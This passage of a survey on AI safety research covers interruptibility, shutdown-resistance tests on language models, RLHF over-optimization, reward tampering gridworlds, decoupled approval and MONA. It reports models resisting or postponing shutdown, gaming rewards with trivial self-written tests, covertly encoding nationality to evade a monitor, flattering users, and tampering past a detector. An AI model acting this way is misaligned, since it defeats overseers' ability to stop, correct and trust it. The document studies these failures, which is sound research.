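An algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself, because both appear to it as changes to its actions. A designer who knows the difference in advance can present the damage as part of the environment, and Q-learning then avoids the whisky. But the designer has to make this distinction for each kind of event.

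In a third environment, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before the real task and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept catching them and they received little reward. Empirical Sarsa stayed in the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw freely. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that received little reward arguably the best, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

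### Interruptions in language-model training

When developers apply reinforcement learning to language models, they mostly use policy-gradient methods, a family that includes A2C. These methods run the model, observe the reward it receives, and make the actions it took more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. They don't estimate the value of the best possible next action.

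Suppose the model in the corridor example tries the corridor and the detour equally often, for an average reward of 6.5. An uninterrupted trip through the corridor earns 3.5 more than average and an interrupted one 6.5 less, so on balance training pushes the model away from the corridor by 1.5 and toward the detour by the same amount. Leike and colleagues list policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether methods of this kind could easily be made safely interruptible.

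Discarding interrupted runs solves the problem in the corridor, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If a gamble gains or loses 10 with equal probability, and an operator always interrupts just before a loss, the remaining runs make it look as if the gamble always gains 10.

Language-model training also doesn't usually include an operator who can press a stop button. The nearest equivalent may be a limit on length. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the report on a recent model, describes reinforcement learning for agents with a window of 44,000 tokens for general tasks and 128,000 for software engineering. The reward comes mainly from automatic checks and an AI judge. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing will presumably fail such checks, and the training then treats the cutoff like any other failure. This encourages the model to finish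 quickly, but not necessarily to interfere with the limit.

The other mismatch is that a language model can know about interruptions before they happen. The learners in the proofs find out about interruptions only by being interrupted, and the right update rule keeps them from learning the pattern. A language model has read about shutdown before its first reward. If it receives a message that the operator will stop it in ten minutes, that information is part of what it observes, and no update rule can remove it. Orseau and Armstrong also set this case aside, suggesting that interruptions scheduled in advance might need a completely different solution, since the agent should then prepare for them without resisting.

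So neither the theorem nor the algorithms carried over to language models. The concept did, along with the off switch as a test problem.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

One later proposal, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, does work with policy gradients. Thornley had proved a theorem on the shutdown problem: under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what it would get by staying on. Like several related theorems, this one depends on the agent having complete preferences, which means that it can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. They should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown.

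In practice, lacking a preference means choosing at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a gridworld in which the agent normally has two steps before shutdown, enough to collect a coin worth 2. A button delays shutdown by one step, which gives the agent time to press it and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always presses the button. The intended agent presses it half the time and, either way, collects the best coin it can reach in the time it has.

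With some further conditions, the random choice implies that an agent facing uncertain outcomes acts as if it had no influence over when shutdown happens. Suppose a short run earns the agent 2 coins and a long run earns it 4, and it can pay 1 coin to raise the chance of a long run from 0.1 to 0.9. An expected-reward maximizer pays, because it expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 if it pays and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 if it doesn't. The agent in the proposal leaves out the probabilities of the two lengths, so it compares 1 + 3 = 4 with 2 + 4 = 6 and doesn't pay.

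To train such agents, Thornley and his co-authors place the agent in the same gridworld many times in a row and reduce the reward for repeating a length. For a coin of value c in round i, the reward is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, since the coin worth 2 on a short run and the coin worth 4 on a long run both count as 1. The first factor rewards variety. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in the first two rounds would get 0.9 for choosing it again and about 1.11 for switching. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random with equal probability.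 Thornley and his co-authors prove that every policy that maximizes this reward both randomizes evenly and collects all it can for each length.

Thornley and colleagues (2025) ran the first experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. They trained simple table-based agents on one gridworld each, and the agents learned both behaviors. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks instead and tested them on 200 gridworlds not used in training. They score usefulness as the fraction of available coins the agent collects for the length it chose, and neutrality as the randomness of that choice, in bits. Agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, scored 0.74 on usefulness and 0.75 on neutrality. Those trained with A2C, another such method, scored 0.75 and 0.77. Their usefulness was 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher than that of agents trained on coins alone,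 possibly because acting randomly reduces overfitting.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of such gridworlds, each with five options to choose from. It scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality. But this is close to the original toy problem, since the model only picks a letter. A later summary of the work, posted as *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a harder test on two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred, a choice they had not been trained on. Training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on about 1% or fewer afterwards. This trial on large networks was only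 partly successful, because an agent that fully matched the theory would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer runs often let an agent do more good, so an agent trained to ignore this will do less. In the small gridworld, an agent that always presses the button collects 4 and the neutral agent averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the figures would be 100 and 51, yet both agents would get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because a measure based on total coins would reward a preference for longer runs, which they want to remove. They reply that outside such simple worlds an agent rarely gets to choose the length of its run outright, so it would not be choosing at random.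 But it would still give no weight to the extra work that a longer run makes possible.

Thorstad also doubts the trade-off is necessary. Thornley's theorem assumes the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. An agent that respects people's wishes may want to keep running and still want to stop once somebody asks, just as a dog may want to eat something from the pavement but drop it on command. It would take experiments to find out whether trained models are like this.

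### Shutdown tests on language models

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

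These rates depend heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% after the researchers clarified that the instruction applied even if the task stayed unfinished. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced the rate to 2%.

The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept an interruption, and given the first more weight. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this in 2025 by explaining to three models exactly what complying would involve. The models stopped resisting, even when told that the shutdown was for wiping them and installing a more capable replacement, which is hard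 to reconcile with self-preservation. Thorstad adds that the resistance that remained after clear instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models, and that nothing harmful depended on the outcome.

The conflict-of-instructions reading seems better supported, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because a model that puts its task ahead of a shutdown order is still hard to stop. One would also expect training that rewards finished tasks to produce this behavior, although Palisade's experiment does not trace it to any particular part of training.

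Newer models resist shutdown less often, at least when they can verify who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven current models to continue the recordings. These came from a benchmark of software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), a benchmark of command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on the software repairs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

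Without the signature check, the rates were mostly much higher. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during command-line tasks. The right response to these requests is to continue the task.

| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, with signature check | Same, without the check | Stopped for a hidden request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
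| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The first two columns cover the command-line tasks. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests when it could not verify them and ignored none when it could, so much of what looks like resistance may be caution about forged instructions. This problem does not arise in the toy models, because only the operator can press the button.

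Distrust does not explain all the non-compliance. In the developers' sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request but asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. The reasons models stated may not be the real causes, but on the command-line tasks the most common was doubt about the request, at 39% of non-compliant responses, and another 22% put the task first. On the software repairs, about half of non-compliant responses gave no reason.

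None of these tests measures safe interruptibility as Orseau and Armstrong defined it, because nobody interrupts the models during training to see what they learn from it. The models may also notice that they are being tested. AI judges found the benchmark recordings easy to recognize as evaluations and the developers' sessions harder. Biyani and colleagues also point out that they measured only what a model does once a request arrives. A model that kept its operator from ever sending a request would count as fully compliant, although this would be much like A2C going out of its way to press the button.

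## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2017: from simulated robots to language models

Safe interruptibility assumes a correct reward, but for many tasks nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. People can still recognize a well-scrambled egg. The paper's method turns such judgments into a reward, and within five years OpenAI was using it to train language models for its customers.

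The method's first tests used simulated robots and Atari games. These are toy models only in a loose sense, because nobody can solve them completely, but each has a known true score. The researchers could hide that score from the agent and use it afterwards to check what the agent had learned.

### From pairs of clips to a reward

A person could in principle score everything an agent does. But deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for anyone to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the person's judgments and used its predictions as the reward. Three processes run at the same time:

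1. The policy acts, and a standard policy-gradient algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the recorded behavior, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the reward network to fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward network assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If these add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

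P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. If the first clip's rewards total 3 and the second's total 1, the formula gives a probability of 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88, that the person picks the first. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is 0.13 and the network changes little, but if they pick the second, the loss is 2.13 and it changes much more. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, so the comparisons determine only differences in reward.

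People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is clearly better. To allow for this, the method assumes that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84. It also averages several reward networks, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons, and asks people about the pairs on which the networks disagree most. This way of choosing pairs was crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

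### What the robots and games showed

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person with a program that always chose whichever of two clips had the higher true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 of the program's comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success.

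Training on human comparisons gave mixed results in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, it worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

Christiano and colleagues also used the method to train a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function was available. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. For the Atari games, they estimated that about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

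One failure resembled problems that came later. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward network had learned only part of the true reward from early play, and the policy maximized that part. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this.

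### From clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. They kept the human choices, the reward network and the policy gradients, but labelers chose the best of four short texts instead of the better of two clips. Both the policy and the reward network started as copies of the pre-trained model, so the reward network did not have to learn English from the comparisons. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's 86% of the time.

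Ziegler and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the learned reward, ρ the starting model, π the model in training, and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0, and a β of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.3. The average of this logarithm over π's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

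The robots had started from random behavior, so drifting away from it did no harm, but a language model that drifts can lose its ability to write. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the human labelers with an automatic classifier of positive sentiment. Without the penalty, the model wrote gibberish such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and the classifier rated the model's output 99.97% likely to be positive.

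Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned the model on summaries that people had written. They collected comparisons in large batches, which made the labelers' work easier to check, and trained the labelers until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on the comparisons, to the human-written ones in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

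InstructGPT extended the method to almost any request a customer might make. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own. The reward network learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training. When an answer was supposed to use only the text provided, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Training also lowered scores on some standard language benchmarks, but mixing in further pre-training recovered most of the loss. The paper traces the technique back to the work on simulated robots and Atari games.

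### Over-optimization of the learned reward

The Pong rallies and the gibberish are both cases of over-optimization, in which further training on a learned reward makes the true result worse. Stiennon and colleagues also observed this with human judges. As they weakened the penalty, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward network's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

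Measuring this precisely with people would take a huge number of judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead let a large reward network play the human. This "gold" network had 6 billion weights and labeled pairs of answers, from which smaller networks learned a proxy reward. Gao and colleagues then optimized the proxy and tracked the gold score, using two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

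Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward network and its training data (this β is not the penalty strength above). Both curves rise steeply, flatten, peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps going up. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a gold score of 1 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers the score to about 0.66. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on n up to 1,000, then found that it still held at 60,000.

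Larger reward networks and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward networks were barely better than chance. In these experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

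They also compared the curves with a toy model in which the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. If the noise is normally distributed and varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. The true reward then grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The measured curves do fall, so either the noise behaves differently or something else is also going wrong.

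A newer toy model does better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the choice of an answer as picking from a set of random draws from a normal distribution, with only pairwise comparisons as a guide. They prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They then trained reward networks on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-weight model, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Developers should therefore let the model drift further as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to log M. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

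### Answers that win comparisons without being right

In both studies, the gold network is right by definition. Human labelers can be wrong. In Atari, the game's score would have revealed their mistakes, but most questions people ask a language model have no such score.

If labelers choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one 70% of the time, a reward network that fits their choices perfectly will give the wrong answer a reward 0.85 higher, since log(0.7/0.3) is 0.85. More comparisons reduce over-optimization, but here they would only make the network reproduce the labelers' mistake more precisely.

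Ziegler and colleagues ran into a mild version of this when they trained a model to summarize text using 60,000 comparisons. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Most of the summaries were accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were mainly checking for copied text, which is quick to do, rather than judging whether the summaries were good. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives a more recent example, the sycophancy of some OpenAI chat models, which tend to flatter users and agree with them.

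Stiennon and colleagues left open what to do when people can't easily judge an answer. They suggested training AI systems to help people judge, and debate between two models is one such proposal.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is still the dominant method for making language models helpful and harmless, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025). Developers also use RLAIF, which is much cheaper, and increasingly use automatic rewards for mathematics and code.

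Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) keeps the comparisons but does without the separate reward network. It relies on a formula for the ideal policy under the drift penalty:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(π/ρ), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The constant cancels when comparing two answers, so developers can put this expression into the 2017 comparison formula and train the language model directly on the pairs.

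Neither alternative eliminates the old failures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods also over-optimize and that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits them well. Çağatan and Zhao write that models trained on automatic rewards have brought new and subtler kinds of reward hacking.

### Why the method carried over

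By the grades set out at the start, learning a reward from human comparisons is an algorithm in regular use. It transferred partly because the 2017 paper proved no theorem whose premises could fail in a larger system. The method needed people who could compare two pieces of behavior and networks that could learn from those comparisons by gradient descent, but it didn't need an explicit utility function, a list of states or an optimal policy. Language models were already trained by gradient descent, and their knowledge of language made the reward easier to learn.

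Earlier work on learning from preferences had used small problems and rewards built from hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues did much of the scaling up when they replaced those features with deep networks, so the later move to language models changed the kind of data more than the learning method.

One can object that the method carried over because it solves an easier problem than the one alignment researchers had posed. The work on shutdown and deference concerned how to keep control of a machine that may be more capable than its overseers and wrong about what they want. Learning from comparisons assumes that the overseers can tell good behavior from bad. Christiano and colleagues said they were targeting tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior. They presented their method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. But the policy received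 only the average of the reward networks' outputs, so the off-switch argument for deference does not apply to it.

Ouyang and colleagues are similarly modest about InstructGPT, saying that it follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than "human values" more broadly. The objection seems right about the hardest cases, where people can't judge the answers or the system has reasons to resist correction. Still, getting a large network to do what people can recognize but can't write down was also an open problem in 2016, and the method made real progress on it.

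## Gridworld test problems and cures for reward tampering, 2015 to 2026

Learning a reward from comparisons works only if people's judgments reach the agent unaltered. An agent that can affect the camera, file or person behind its reward can also score highly by manipulating them. This is reward tampering, a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that measures or delivers its reward. Researchers had a toy model of it by 2015.

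### The agent that blocks the camera

The model comes from Stuart Armstrong, who had also proposed utility indifference. Gwern Branwen's page *AI Risk Demos* describes the setup. A board of 5 by 7 squares holds six movable blocks and a hole. Pushing a block into the hole gives the agent a chance of a reward, but the designer wants only one block in the hole. A camera covers the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent can increase its expected reward by first pushing a block in front of the camera and then pushing several others into the hole.

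An agent can learn to block the camera without understanding cameras. Branwen put a neural-network version of Q-learning into Armstrong's world, and it learned the trick after perhaps 100,000 attempts. An agent like this finds the trick by chance and gradually repeats it more often, so an observer would have time to notice. But an agent that plans with a model of the board could find the trick before its first move. Branwen suggests that such a planner might push in one block when it has little time to search and block the camera when it has more.

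### A suite of boards with hidden scores

The suite that Leike and colleagues released in 2017 has nine gridworlds covering eight problems. In the four specification problems, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The two are the same in the four robustness problems, but something makes the reward hard to earn reliably.

| Problem | What the board contains | What the designers wanted |
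| --- | --- | --- |
| *Specification* | | |
| Safe interruptibility | An off switch and a button that disables it | Leave the button alone |
| Side effects | A box that the shortest path pushes into a corner | Keep the box movable |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut that costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Never take the shortcut |
| Reward gaming | A boat race; a tomato garden with a bucket | Complete laps; water the tomatoes |
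| *Robustness* | | |
| Self-modification | Whisky that makes later moves mostly random | Walk around it |
| Distributional shift | Lava that moves by one square after training | Still avoid it |
| Adversaries | A friend or a foe who decides which box holds the reward | Adapt to either |
| Safe exploration | An island surrounded by water | Stay dry, even while learning |

In the boat race, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns 3 points every second step, for a net of 150 − 100 = 50 points in a 100-step episode. Proper laps earn the same, so the visible reward gives the agent no reason to go around the track. In the garden, the agent earns points for every tomato that looks watered, and putting the bucket over its head makes all of them look watered.

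Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, the two agents from the off-switch experiment, on these boards. Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, went back and forth in the boat race, trapped the box and used the bucket. When the lava moved, they sometimes went straight into it.

An agent can't learn from the visible reward that the bucket is a cheat and not a legitimate way to water. Leike and colleagues accept this, though one could object that it makes the specification problems unfair. They chose such problems because real rewards also omit things, and more capable agents will not correct the omission by themselves, since learning what the designers forgot to reward doesn't increase an agent's reward the way learning to avoid the lava does.

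"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) argues that an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple gridworld is unlikely to be safe where testing is much harder. Passing the tests doesn't prove that an algorithm is safe, and tuning an agent to the hidden scores would be no progress at all. The paper favors methods that generalize, such as a bias toward reversible actions or human feedback collected outside the test.

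### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. A household robot that rewrites the code computing its reward is tampering with the function. A gardening robot that puts a bucket over its head, so that every plant looks watered, is tampering with the input.

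One cure for the rewriting problem is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose a robot's reward function gives 10 points for a clean kitchen and 0 for a dirty one, and the robot could change it to always return 100. If the robot maximizes the reward it will receive, it changes the code. If it judges plans by its current function, changing the code and leaving the kitchen dirty scores 0, so it cleans the kitchen for 10 points.

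This doesn't help with the bucket, because the current function would still give full reward when the tomatoes only look watered. The designer would also have to make the function score the agent's best estimate of the tomatoes' actual condition. Everitt and colleagues analyze both types of tampering with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. They describe design principles that together stop both types of tampering from being useful to the agent as a means to its goal.

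The method requires an agent that learns a model of the world and a model of the reward, then plans by choosing its policy entirely through simulation within those models. In ordinary policy-gradient training, a language model only receives a score for its answer and never applies a reward function to its plans. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover language models, though the distinction between the two types of tampering is still useful for them.

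### Feedback about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval needs no planner and works with policy gradients. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. Since approval already accounts for the future, the agent can be myopic, maximizing approval one step at a time with a discount factor of 0.

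A myopic agent can still learn to tamper if an action can corrupt the feedback on itself. Suppose the supervisor gives working a 1 and tampering a 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives in that step. The agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only that answer. If the agent tampers half the time, the feedback on either action rises by an average of 5. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

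The proof assumes that the corruption raises or lowers all answers equally. An assistant that talks its user into liking one particular action violates this assumption, and Uesato and colleagues concede that many realistic forms of tampering do too.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the number that the agent receives as feedback. The agent's task is to collect apples, but it can also push or throw the blocks.

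| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
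| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% presumably reflects blocks it knocked by accident. Most of the improvement came from myopic approval. Agents trained with it disturbed the blocks only when they came across them while collecting apples, and decoupling removed much of the remaining disturbance.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

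The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so the network was a much better supervisor than a real one would be. *REALab* (2020) also acknowledges that its environment offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real world does, and that the blocks in it are less related to the agent's task than human feedback usually is.

### MONA and the return of the camera

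Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took myopic approval to language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the whole return:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA chooses each action to maximize only the immediate reward plus an approval term:

r₁ + A₁

A₁ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

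For example, a model might write tests and then write the program those tests will grade. Suppose an overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the program then earns 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two rewards, so it favors trivial tests (0.8 + 1 = 1.8) over thorough ones (0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4). MONA trains the test-writing step only on the overseer's score, so it favors thorough tests. The reward for passing the tests affects only the programming step. Even if the overseer can't tell the two kinds of tests apart, MONA doesn't push the model toward trivial ones.

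In one of their three tests, Farquhar and colleagues used a version of Armstrong's board reduced to 4 by 4 squares and two boxes. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A second box makes up for as many as 100 extra steps, and episodes last only 50, so blocking the camera raises the score. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block it, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. MONA training also corrected a neural network that started out blocking the camera every time. But the approval used in MONA training came from an already solved version of the board. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to perform well, though they could still find settings where it didn't block the camera.

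The other two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the test-writing task, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times by about step 500 of training. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on tests it had not written.

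In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model beat this without triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

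So an algorithm and a test problem both carried over from the toy setting, and the evidence qualifies as a trial on a large network, though a limited one. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and Google DeepMind designed them to provoke this failure. In the programming task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They dropped another task, a series of auctions, because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. Outsiders can rerun the gridworld experiment from published code, but the language-model training relied on details that the company kept private.

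### What MONA costs

A MONA model learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that if the approval is based on an expert's own expected results, MONA earns at least as much measured reward as that expert. But ordinary training can earn more, and when the reward is correct, the higher score reflects better performance.

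A developer might base approval on actual results to recover it, but this brings the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used its score as approval for the summary. The model in training learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs. Smaller steps help, but someone must choose a size at which an overseer can still judge each step. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered detectable and not very dangerous, and proposed it for much more capable systems.

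### Language models on the old boards

The test problems have outlasted most of the cures. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests language-model agents on five of the 2017 gridworlds and on five written scenarios that pose the same problems in workplace situations such as a database migration.

Çağatan and Zhao converted all nine boards to text. Their prompts gave the model the board and the possible moves but not the goal, rewards or dangers. In the absent supervisor test, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 visible points and 13.4 hidden points, a gap they count as gaming the reward. But the gap doesn't show that the model exploited the supervisor's absence. The hidden score always deducts 30 points for the shortcut, while the visible score deducts them only in the supervised half of episodes, so a model that always took the shortcut would show an average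 gap of 15. The model may not have known about the penalty.

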